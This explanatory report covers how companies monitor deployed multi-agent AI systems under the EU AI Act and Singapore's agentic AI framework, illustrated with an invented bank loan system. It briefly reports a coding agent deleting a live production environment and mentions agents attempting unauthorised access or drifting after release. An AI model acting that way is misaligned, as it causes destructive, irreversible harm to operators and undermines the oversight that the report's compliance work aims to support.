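# Monitoring Deployed AI Agents for Regulatory Compliance and Safety

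## AI agents, their messages and the meaning of monitoring

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. A chatbot asked about interest rates only produces text, while an agent built on the same model can also look up the customer's account, fill in a form, send an email, and choose its next step based on the results. Companies now run several agents together, giving each a narrow job and letting them pass work to one another with little human involvement. Some do this in fields such as lending or medicine, where a regulator already holds the company accountable. Monitoring, broadly defined, means trying to find out what these systems do once they are in use. It covers the messages agents send one another, which customers never see.

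Testing before release does not replace monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give two reasons: most tests take place in controlled settings, and the same system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, they also find that the field has barely begun to agree on its vocabulary. If a bank and its supervisor mean different things by "monitoring", they can agree on a rule and still disagree about whether the bank has followed it.

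### Agents and tool calls

The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that no clear legal definition existed at the end of 2025. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges the lack of consensus in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives a more precise definition, which is more useful to anyone who has to check an agent's work. It describes a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, where a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the system runs.

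*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls the sequence of steps in a run an execution path. Each step has a type (a call to the language model, the use of a tool, a delegation to another agent), an input and an output. Nobody can predict the path from the program code alone, because two runs on the same task may take different paths. A checker also needs to know what happened before a step to judge it. For example, a credit agent may normally open an applicant's bank statements, but doing so is a breach of privacy if the applicant withdrew the application ten minutes earlier. How unpredictable an agent is depends on its design. IMDA notes that most business deployments are hybrids, in which fixed rules govern part of the work and the model has some freedom in the rest.

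An agent affects the world through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do something, such as read a database or make a payment. The model produces a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, and the software around the model passes it on. The tool then runs, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) stresses that each call is also an authenticated action, made under the agent's identity and with the access rights that somebody has given it.

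*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases its account of governed agents on the distinction between model output, agent decision and agent action. In a lending system, the output might be a paragraph stating that the applicant's income is sufficient, the decision an approval, and the action a new entry in the loan ledger. A reviewer who reads only the paragraphs could miss a ledger entry that does not match them.

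### Agents in combination

One reason to use several agents, according to IMDA, is that the operator can set each agent's tools and permissions separately, whereas a single agent would need access to everything. IMDA describes three simple patterns. In a sequence, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a supervisor pattern, one agent coordinates specialist agents and calls on them as needed. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another when needed. Real systems often combine these patterns.

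How agents are connected determines how many pairs can exchange messages directly. Ten agents in a sequence form nine such pairs, as do a supervisor and nine specialists. In a swarm of ten, where any agent may hand work to any other, there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs to monitor.

Two open protocols cover much of this communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which originated at the AI company Anthropic, standardises how an agent reaches its tools. Its specification sets the format of requests and replies, and allows servers to offer data, prompt templates and functions for a model to execute. In the version released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), no session links one request to the next, and each request includes the tool's name in a header outside the message body.

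The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects: an agent card (a public description of what an agent can do and how to reach it), a task with an identifier and a state, the messages about that task, and the artifact, which is whatever the task produced. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the delegating agent gets the card, the task's states and the result, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

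Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. In *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (August 2026), the foundation claims that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that it is in production use in financial services, among other sectors. The claim comes from a promoter of A2A, and the announcement names no lender.

### An invented example: four agents and a loan

This example is invented, but each part of the system has a counterpart in the protocols just described. A bank with customers in the European Union uses four agents to handle consumer-loan applications. An intake agent reads the application and collects any missing information. An identity agent, built and run by an outside vendor, verifies the applicant's identity. A credit agent estimates the risk that she will not repay, and a decision agent approves or refuses the loan. The bank receives 2,000 applications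 a day, and each generates 50 messages between agents, for a total of 100,000 messages a day, or an average of slightly more than one a second.

In one application, a woman asks to borrow 8,000 euros over three years and uploads a payslip and a photograph of her passport. The intake agent extracts her income, employer and existing debts and saves a summary in a shared case folder. It then opens an A2A task with the vendor's identity agent and attaches the photograph. The task's state changes to "working" and then to "input required", because the photograph is blurred. The intake agent obtains a better one from the applicant and sends it on, and the identity agent closes the task with the result "identity confirmed". The bank has a task number, a series of states and that result, but it cannot see which registers the vendor's agent searched or how it resolved a misspelt street name.

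The intake agent tells the decision agent that the file is complete. The bank's engineers have set up the credit agent as a tool, so the decision agent gets an assessment by making a tool call. The credit agent then opens the summary in the case folder, requests a report from a credit bureau through an ordinary tool, and returns a risk estimate with two sentences of explanation. The decision agent compares the estimate with the bank's lending rules, approves the loan, and makes one last tool call to send the offer to the applicant.

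### What counts as agent-to-agent traffic

Agent-to-agent traffic means the messages, data and delegated tasks that agents send one another, directly or through shared storage. The loan example includes one easy case and two harder ones.

The request to the identity agent is easy to classify as a message between agents because one agent addressed it to another. It would still count as one if the two had used a private format instead of A2A.

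The summary in the case folder is a less obvious example of agent-to-agent traffic, since the intake agent addressed it to nobody. It should still count because the credit agent acts on it. Suppose the intake agent misread the payslip and recorded a monthly income of 5,200 euros when the true figure was 2,500. The error would reach the lending decision through the file, while every direct message in the case looked normal. IMDA observes that multi-agent systems often require agents to share context, memory and intermediate outputs. Without a limit, every saved file would count as traffic. A sensible limit is to treat a file as the output of a tool call until a second agent reads it, and as agent-to-agent traffic from then on.

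The credit agent's assessment reached the decision agent as the result of a tool call, so a monitor that sorted traffic by protocol would class it as agent-to-tool communication. But its content is another agent's judgement, which can vary as any agent's output can. The people behind the protocols accept that the categories overlap. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, write that a skill offered by an agent can appear as an MCP tool if it is simple enough to call in that way, and that the boundary between the protocols "depends on the interaction rather than the code behind the endpoint". That is a reasonable rule for an engineer choosing a protocol, but a monitor has to classify traffic by the code behind the endpoint. The assessment therefore counts as agent-to-agent traffic, and the credit bureau's report, which conventional software compiled, does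 not. The two may look much alike to the caller, so where an outside company runs the tool, the bank may have to ask whether an agent produces the results.

A2A messages alone would be far easier to count, but limiting the term to them would let an operator take an exchange out of the definition by moving it to a shared folder, without changing what the agents do.

Delegation also passes on authority. According to *Who Governs the Machine?*, agents in a chain hand over credentials as well as instructions, and companies seldom verify the trust between them cryptographically or assign responsibility for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats every handoff as an event to record and says the receiving agent's authority should be a subset of the sender's. If the intake agent gives the vendor a key to the case folder to fetch one photograph, the record should show that it handed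 over the key as well as what it requested.

### Logging, runtime monitoring, audit and human oversight

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment. That definition covers both a yearly survey of borrowers and a program that blocks a payment within milliseconds. They divide the field into six categories and report that one of these, compliance monitoring, took up a comparatively small share of both the workshop remarks and the literature. The difficulties people raised about compliance monitoring were more about what to monitor than how to do it.

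The broad definition of monitoring obscures the distinction a regulated company most needs, which is whether anyone can still do something about the event. It covers four activities that differ in who looks, when they look, and what they can still change.

| Activity | Who looks | When | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Nobody; software records events automatically | As each event happens | Nothing |
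| Runtime monitoring | Software: fixed rules, a statistical detector or another model | While the task is under way | The task itself: raise an alert, hold a message, stop an agent |
| Audit | A reviewer with a stated standard to check against | Later, often at set intervals | Future runs, and remedies for past ones |
| Human oversight | A person with authority over the system | Before, during or after an action, depending on the design | Whatever that authority covers: approve, refuse, pause, reverse |

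A log that nobody reads is still worth having because runtime monitors and auditors both need records, but it does not protect applicants on the day their applications are handled.

The strictest form of runtime monitoring is runtime verification, which *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes as checking an execution against a specification. For the bank, one rule in the specification might be that no offer is sent until the identity task has closed with a match. Software checks each step against that rule as it occurs. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari and Klassen (2026) propose monitors that also predict violations, so that the system can intervene before they happen. They distinguish this from log auditing, which examines the finished record.

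How quick a check must be to count as runtime monitoring depends on the action. A check that takes ten minutes is quick enough for a draft assessment that will sit in a queue for an hour. It is too slow for a loan offer, because the applicant may have accepted by then, and IMDA gives entry into a contract as an example of an action that is hard to reverse. Receiving a task update from a remote agent also does not imply control over that agent, as *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* points out. The bank can only refuse the identity agent's result or ask the vendor to cancel the task.

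Human oversight is the least distinct of the four because it can overlap with the others. IMDA describes a range of arrangements, from a person approving every action to the agent working without approval while a person observes and may audit its actions afterwards. In the latter arrangement, oversight of any single decision is more or less an audit.

IMDA reports that Dayos, a business-software firm, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review to decide how much its agent could do alone. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos accepts a two-week delay in auditing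 password resets because it can undo every one of them. A bank could not undo all its loan offers, so it has a weaker case for relying on audits alone.

### Who answers for the agents

A governed environment is a setting in which an agent's operator answers to a regulator, or to binding internal rules, for what the agent does. This differs from the "governed runtime" of *Agentao* (2026), which is a software layer that applies explicit policy to an agent's actions and records the outcomes. A bank is in a governed environment whether or not it has installed such a layer, while a hobbyist can install one without answering to anyone for what the agent does.

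The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, divides responsibility between providers and deployers and gives each its own monitoring duties. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. These roles are defined for each system, so one company can hold both. In the example, the vendor is the provider of the identity agent and the bank is its deployer. The bank is also a provider, because it built the other three agents and put the whole loan system into service under its own name.

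The division of roles does not match who has what information. Rao and colleagues reviewed literature that found developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information needed for monitoring after deployment. The bank can record the messages that enter and leave its own agents, but only the vendor can record the steps inside the identity agent. If both companies rent their language models from a third, neither can inspect the models' internal workings.

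## Monitoring duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which are AI systems put to uses the Act lists, such as judging whether a person will repay a loan. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's regulatory position depends on its field, its external actions and the people whose rights those actions affect, not on its internal design. The bank's loan system is therefore high-risk, even though it splits the work among four agents. As both provider and deployer, the bank has two sets of monitoring duties.

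### When the duties start

The duties in Chapter III of the Act, which include logging, human oversight and all deployer obligations, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as lending and recruitment. For AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council set these dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Much of the guidance that companies consult still gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026. The lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late.

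The postponement covers only Chapter III. The articles on post-market monitoring (72) and incident reports (73) are in Chapter IX, and *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the Act, still gives the date of 2 August 2026, which is formally correct. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is among those postponed, so providers probably have no duties under either article before December 2027. This is an inference from how the articles fit together, and a careful bank would have its procedures ready earlier.

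A bank that already runs such a system may have even more time. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the loan system is running in November 2027 and the bank does not change it after that, the duties may never start. But few agent systems stay unchanged for long. Replacing the credit agent would very probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether a new version of the underlying language model would count, because the exemption depends on the system's design and the bank may not have chosen the update.

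### Logs and instructions for reading them

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider must supply this capability because the deployer and the authorities, among others, later depend on the record. Under Article 12(2), the log need only cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, supporting the provider's post-market monitoring, and letting the deployer monitor operation. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a lender, for example, has to work out its own list from these purposes.

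In the example application, the intake agent misread the payslip and recorded too high an income. To recognise the risk afterwards, the bank needs log entries for the saved summary, the credit agent's opening of that file, the risk estimate and the offer. Without the first entry, the rest of the log would appear to show a sound decision based on a good income.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* claims that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, bad delegation, or oversight that nobody exercised, which a list of technical events does not show. The paper concerns people working with AI, but delegation can fail between two agents in much the same way. No court has tested this interpretation, but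 it has some support in the text, since Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and names no technical format. Even a complete log might not prove compliance.

Article 13 also requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. In the bank, the engineers must therefore explain the logs to the lending department. A loan officer who finds the entry "input required" needs to know that the identity agent was waiting for a better photograph. She also needs a way to join the entries from different agents into a trace, the linked record of all steps in one task. The Act does not require a shared case number, but without one the instructions could give her little help in joining the entries.

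### Oversight by people

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to follow its operation, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override its decisions, and stop it in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. *Article 26* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires the deployer to choose the overseers and ensure they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

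The loan system has a simple safe state before the offer goes out, in which the bank holds the offer and a loan officer takes over the file. But if the officer presses stop while the vendor's agent is checking the passport, only the bank's three agents halt. The vendor's agent continues until it accepts a request to cancel. Once the applicant has accepted the offer, stopping the agents no longer helps.

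The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies tend to point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight. It would prefer to see a named reviewer, that person's power to decide, the trigger for an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. In the loan system, the trigger needs the most thought because it determines which of the 100,000 daily messages a person looks at.

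### Keeping the logs

Providers must keep the logs under Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and deployers must do so under Article 26(6). Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

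At 100,000 messages a day, six months comes to roughly 18 million messages. Six months is also short for the three-year loan in the example, since a dispute could begin in the second year. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on systems in the listed uses, and a bank that has deleted the trace would struggle to give one. The IAPP notes that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often cannot show that it covers the AI system in question.

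Both retention duties cover only logs the company controls. The vendor controls the logs of the steps inside the identity agent and may have no duty to keep them. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes biometric verification systems, whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. If the identity agent does only that, it is probably not high-risk on its own, in which case Article 19 does not apply to the vendor. The vendor could then delete the record of how the agent resolved a misspelt street name as soon as the next day without anyone breaching the Act's retention rules.

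### Agreements with suppliers

The bank can use Article 25(4) to close that gap. Both the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, so that the provider can fully comply. The European Parliament and Council have also added breaches of this duty to those that can be fined under Article 99(4), up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

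The article does not mention logs by name, so the bank has to ask for them. A useful agreement with the identity vendor would cover a record of each step behind a result, how long the vendor keeps that record, how soon the bank can obtain it, and notice before the agent changes. A2A does not provide any of this by itself. The bank also needs agreements with its language model supplier and the credit bureau. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

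Different rules apply to repurposed agents. If the bank had adapted a general office assistant to assess credit instead of building an agent for the job, that change of purpose would have made the bank the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25(2), the assistant's maker would then have to cooperate closely with the bank, hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough, so a cautious maker has good reason to include it.

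### Monitoring by the deployer and by the provider

Deployers must monitor the system's operation based on the instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when they use it as instructed, Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and to suspend its use.

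Under the Act, a bank counts as meeting the deployer's monitoring obligation if it complies with the internal-governance rules in financial law. On a plain reading, the bank must still suspend a risky system and report incidents.

The provider's duty is heavier. *Article 72* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to set up a post-market monitoring system that actively and systematically collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the provider must use it to check that the AI system still meets the requirements of Chapter III. The provider must also describe the monitoring in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The effort may be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

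For lending systems, a bank may build these elements into the monitoring it already does under financial law, provided that the level of protection is equivalent. This is more demanding than the relief for deployers. A bank that buys a finished loan system can meet its monitoring duty through ordinary governance, but one that builds its own must still include the AI Act's elements and monitor that particular product. In the example, the plan might include checks that a general governance rule would not require, such as having staff compare the income in 200 saved summaries a week with the payslips behind them and count how often the vendor's agent reverses its own result.

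### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where it occurred. For a bank's lending system, that authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor.

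The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, by the law firm Freshfields, gives the outer limits as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of an ordinary serious incident and two days for a widespread infringement. The two-day limit also covers disruption of critical infrastructure, and *Article 73* in the European Commission's consolidated text sets ten days for a death. The provider may submit an incomplete first report. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is a problem when a vendor can update an agent without asking. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

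The likely incident for the loan system is discrimination. For example, the intake agent might regularly misread payslips from one country, so that the bank refuses people of that origin more often than others with the same income. If the bank learns of this on 1 March 2028 and concludes that the agent is the probable cause, it must report the incident by 16 March at the latest. This is the only kind of incident that a bank would certainly have to report, because under Article 73(9), providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law need to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

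The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a bank that monitors badly also reports late. The duty to collect data actively is meant to prevent this. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as a way to hold providers accountable and as an early-warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. The warning is early only in a limited sense, since the duty to report begins after harm. If the decision agent had noticed the wrong income before any offer went out, the bank would have had nothing to report, even if the same error had occurred a hundred times. The Commission opened a consultation on the draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, after the Act's 2 August deadline for guidance.

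### Whether the Act reaches messages between agents

No article of the Act mentions messages between agents. Nannini and colleagues consider the lack of a legal definition of "agent" deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems and is neutral about their design. The Omnibus added the term "Agentic AI" to the law, but only in Annex XIV, which lists the codes that outside assessment bodies use to state which kinds of system they are competent to assess. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently have their own codes there, so the new entry does not affect a loan system.

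Coverage therefore depends on general wording, and Article 12 provides the strongest support. It requires the system to be able to record events that help to reveal a risk, regardless of the channel. An A2A message, a tool call and a summary in a shared folder all count as events. The handover of a wrong income figure clearly meets the requirement for recording.

Article 72(2) comes closest to naming the subject. It requires the monitoring to include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems" where relevant. As the provider, the bank first decides what is relevant, but its discretion is limited because the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can ask for the plan and see what the bank left out. Leaving out interaction would be reasonable for a chatbot that works alone. It would be very hard to defend for the loan system, because the credit agent's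 estimate depends on the intake agent's summary, and the approval depends on that estimate.

The phrase "other AI systems" is ambiguous, because the Act does not explain when several agents count as one system. The sentence covers exchanges with the vendor's identity agent either way, but it covers messages among the bank's own three agents only if each agent is a separate system. This matters little as long as the bank treats the whole arrangement as one high-risk system, because internal messages then fall under the logging duty and the general duty to analyse performance.

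Monitoring has a gap if the bank declares only the credit agent high-risk and treats the intake agent as a separate, ordinary system. Article 12 would not then require the intake agent to log anything, and the misread payslip would reach the high-risk system from outside. The sentence on interaction would be the main monitoring provision that helped the bank trace the error to its source.

Even on a generous reading of "analysis", a monthly study of a sample of cases could satisfy Article 72. The article sets no interval and does not require anyone to read every message or software to hold a message before the next agent acts on it. The best legal argument for such runtime monitoring comes from Article 14, which requires that people be able to notice anomalies. They cannot do so by reading more than one message a second, so software has to select messages for them first. This argument relies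 on the article's purpose, since its wording does not mention automated checks.

### Two views of how well the Act fits

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They examine performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight, of which oversight bears most directly on monitoring. They argue that the Act assumes people can understand what a system is doing and can halt or reverse it, whereas an agent may complete an irreversible transaction before anyone reacts, with no safe state to return to. They illustrate the damage an agent can do with Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which by their account deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. They also object that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter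 of human attention, when control over agents depends on technical means such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

Article 12 requires automated logs, so the objection about logging is too strong. The objection about anomaly detection holds, because no article requires providers to use software to search those logs for problems.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also argue that the Act's measure of accuracy presupposes a correct answer, which many agent tasks do not have. Lending is a mixed case. Monitoring can test the intake agent's accuracy daily because the figure it takes from a payslip is either right or wrong. Evidence on the decision agent arrives more slowly, since the bank learns whether an approval was sound only months or years later, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

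Nannini and colleagues think there is a workable way to comply with the existing law. They consider the provider's basic task to be listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, and working out which legal duties each item triggers. Part of such an inventory for the loan system might look like this.

| Action | What moves | Other party | AI Act duties to consider |
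|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent saves a summary | Income, employer, debts | Credit agent, through the case folder | Logging (12); performance analysis (72) |
| Intake agent opens an identity task | Passport photograph | Outside vendor | Logging (12); supplier agreement (25); analysis of interaction (72) |
| Credit agent requests a report | Applicant's identity and credit history | Credit bureau | Logging (12); supplier agreement (25) |
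| Decision agent requests an assessment | Risk estimate and explanation | Credit agent | Logging (12); performance analysis (72) |
| Decision agent sends the offer | Loan terms | Applicant | Logging (12); ability to intervene (14) |

An inventory like this shows the bank where to record and whom to contract with. It would also expose an attempt to leave out the intake agent, since it shows that the credit agent's data comes from there. It is less useful for catching errors carried through a sequence of actions, because each action that passes on the wrong income is permitted. Someone has to compare the payslip with the summary to find the error, and neither the inventory nor the Act requires that comparison.

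Nannini and colleagues caution that agents can change their behaviour after release as they accumulate memory and respond to feedback. At some point the change may amount to a substantial modification, which would put the system's original assessment in doubt. They conclude that if nobody can trace how a high-risk agent system's behaviour has drifted, the system cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If the decision agent slowly became more lenient and the bank could not establish when or why, the bank would not meet these requirements even with a complete inventory.

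The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Nannini and colleagues argue more convincingly that the duties cover agents, and the loan example supports this. Gardhouse and Oueslati are right that a provider cannot tell from the Act how much agent monitoring is enough. Both teams look to standards and official guidance for the answer, but Nannini and colleagues report that as of early 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

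### The missing template and the draft standards

The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council have removed that requirement, reasoning that providers need room to fit monitoring to their own organisations. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The lending duties start three months later. That is little time to redesign the logs of a system with four agents, so a bank that waits for the template before choosing which events to record will probably be late.

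Two technical standards should eventually specify the details of logging. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that Europe is also preparing to adopt, covers logging by AI systems. The European draft matters more legally because, once the Commission accepts a harmonised standard and publishes a reference to it, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

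Neither gave providers that assurance in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues worked from January drafts of both. They describe prEN 18229-1 as a working draft that had not yet gone to public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Its detailed text was still confidential and open to change. The European standards bodies had adopted exceptional measures to speed up the late drafts and were aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to address agents explicitly, starting with human oversight. Nannini and colleagues expect the drafts to address agents within their general scope, but cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that the standards would probably not deal fully with the risks.

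Spain has given more practical help than the Commission. Its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued non-binding guides to the Act, including guide 13 on post-market monitoring and guide 14 on serious incidents. Providers can use these two to structure their monitoring plan and reporting procedure while the Commission's template is pending. The guides first appeared before the Omnibus, so a bank should take its dates from the amended Act.

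### Duties on the makers of general-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers the language model that the bank's agents run on. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models, those that the Act regards as posing systemic risk, must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, notes that the Commission's draft guidance does not address this duty and advises companies subject to both regimes to align their procedures.

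The bank has no duties under these rules merely because it uses such a model. But a model company that sells its own high-risk agent can be subject to both regimes. The Omnibus generally has the AI Office supervise such systems when the same corporate group makes the model and the system, and the group then reports serious incidents to that office. Financial institutions' lending systems are an exception and stay under national supervisors.

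The model company can rarely see what happens in the bank's case folder, and each output of its model may look harmless on its own. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges risks that arise only from interactions between agents. But the code gives no guidance on how to reduce these risks and leaves open whether model providers bear any responsibility for them.

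## Monitoring rules and guidance outside the EU AI Act

Outside the AI Act, the clearest advice to record messages between agents is in a non-binding document. Binding rules for banks, brokers and device makers mostly predate such agents and do not mention their messages. A company therefore needs to know how binding each text is, as well as what it covers.

Binding law carries penalties or lets an authority order a change. A supervisory expectation is a practice that a regulator looks for when it inspects a firm. The firm may depart from it but should be able to explain why. A certifiable standard is voluntary until a customer or contract demands it, and an outside auditor then checks whether the company meets it. Nobody checks whether a company follows voluntary guidance unless the company chooses to.

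### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a note by the law firm CMS, also treats it as a best-practice guide. Companies do not break the law merely by ignoring the framework.

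In version 1.0, IMDA recommends that organisations continuously monitor and log their agents' behaviour so that they can stop a workflow when something goes wrong, find the cause of an incident, and audit at regular intervals. IMDA's example of when to stop a workflow is an agent that attempts unauthorised access. It mentions messages between agents only under the second purpose, where it writes that logging and tracing each step of a workflow, along with "agent-to-agent interactions", helps to identify points of failure. A bank could record all 100,000 daily messages, open them only after a complaint, and still follow that sentence, the only one that mentions such messages.

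IMDA's advice on alerts goes further, although it does not mention these messages specifically. It suggests fixed thresholds (such as too many repeated tool calls within a set time), statistical methods that detect unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents. The misread payslip would not cross a threshold for unauthorised access or repeated calls, because every agent used its tools normally. A statistical detector would probably miss the error too, since 5,200 euros a month is a plausible income. A monitoring agent that could open the payslip and compare it with the summary would have the best chance of catching it.

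Under IMDA's scheme, the intervention depends on the severity of the alert. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a high-priority one might halt the agent until a person has assessed the alert. A catastrophic malfunction or compromise may require the organisation to terminate the agent and switch to a fallback. In the loan system, a misspelt street name could wait until Friday's review, but a mismatch between payslip and summary would put the offer on hold. If the decision agent began sending offers to people who had never applied, the bank would shut it down and have loan officers process applications by hand.

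IMDA gives no figures, for example a limit on repeated calls or a deadline for reviewers to respond. It asks organisations to decide what they want from monitoring and to prioritise high-risk activities, such as financial transactions and changes to database records. This flexibility is sensible in a framework that covers both coding assistants and payroll, but two banks could follow it equally closely and catch very different shares of their errors.

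### What version 1.5 changed

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The June edition's list of changes differs from the May list only by a case study from the drug company MSD. The sentence about agent-to-agent interactions has not changed since January, but the advice around it is more detailed.

IMDA now recommends monitoring on several layers, such as exchanges between users and agents, calls from agents to tools, and the model's reasoning. Its examples do not include exchanges between agents. This matters little for the credit agent, because the decision agent calls it as a tool. It matters more for the summary in the case folder, because a monitor of tool calls might record the intake agent saving a file and the credit agent opening one, but not connect the two events. IMDA also suggests OpenTelemetry, an open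 standard for recording traces, which can help a bank connect them.

Version 1.5 also adds that nobody should be able to delete the records of failures and problematic runs. It recommends some human review to detect behaviour that nobody anticipated, and using monitoring results to improve later tests. It also covers monitoring the people who approve agents' actions, through their override rates and response times. If a loan officer approves 300 held offers in an hour and rejects none, the bank has reason to doubt that she read them.

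The AI Act leaves it unclear whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Under IMDA's new advice on managing changes, model updates trigger a change review and may need a full governance review, whereas a small prompt refinement may need only a light one. Other triggers include modified tools, degraded performance and changes in regulation. The advice does not settle the European legal question, but a bank that followed it would at least have a dated record of each update and what it checked.

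Some of the design advice would also make monitoring easier. IMDA recommends that organisations limit shared memory. It also recommends that agents communicate in structured formats instead of free text, to reduce the risk that unintended instructions pass between them. If the intake agent has to put monthly income in a numerical field, ordinary software can compare that number with a figure from the payslip. If the agent writes a paragraph about the applicant's finances instead, another language model may have to interpret it first, and that model can also make mistakes.

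IMDA tells organisations that use outside agents to ask suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls and access history. If a supplier doesn't offer them, the organisation should consider another product, build its own, or limit what the agent may do. For example, the bank could stop sending passport photographs to an identity vendor that keeps no usable logs.

### What the companies in the framework do

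In the case studies, some companies limit what agents can do before relying on monitoring. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents in its private-banking subsidiary to draft memos on where clients' wealth comes from. The agents extract information, draft and check, but only when a predefined workflow triggers them. People validate the result, and the system makes no credit, onboarding or risk decisions on its own. This example is therefore weak evidence that a bank could safely let four agents approve a loan.

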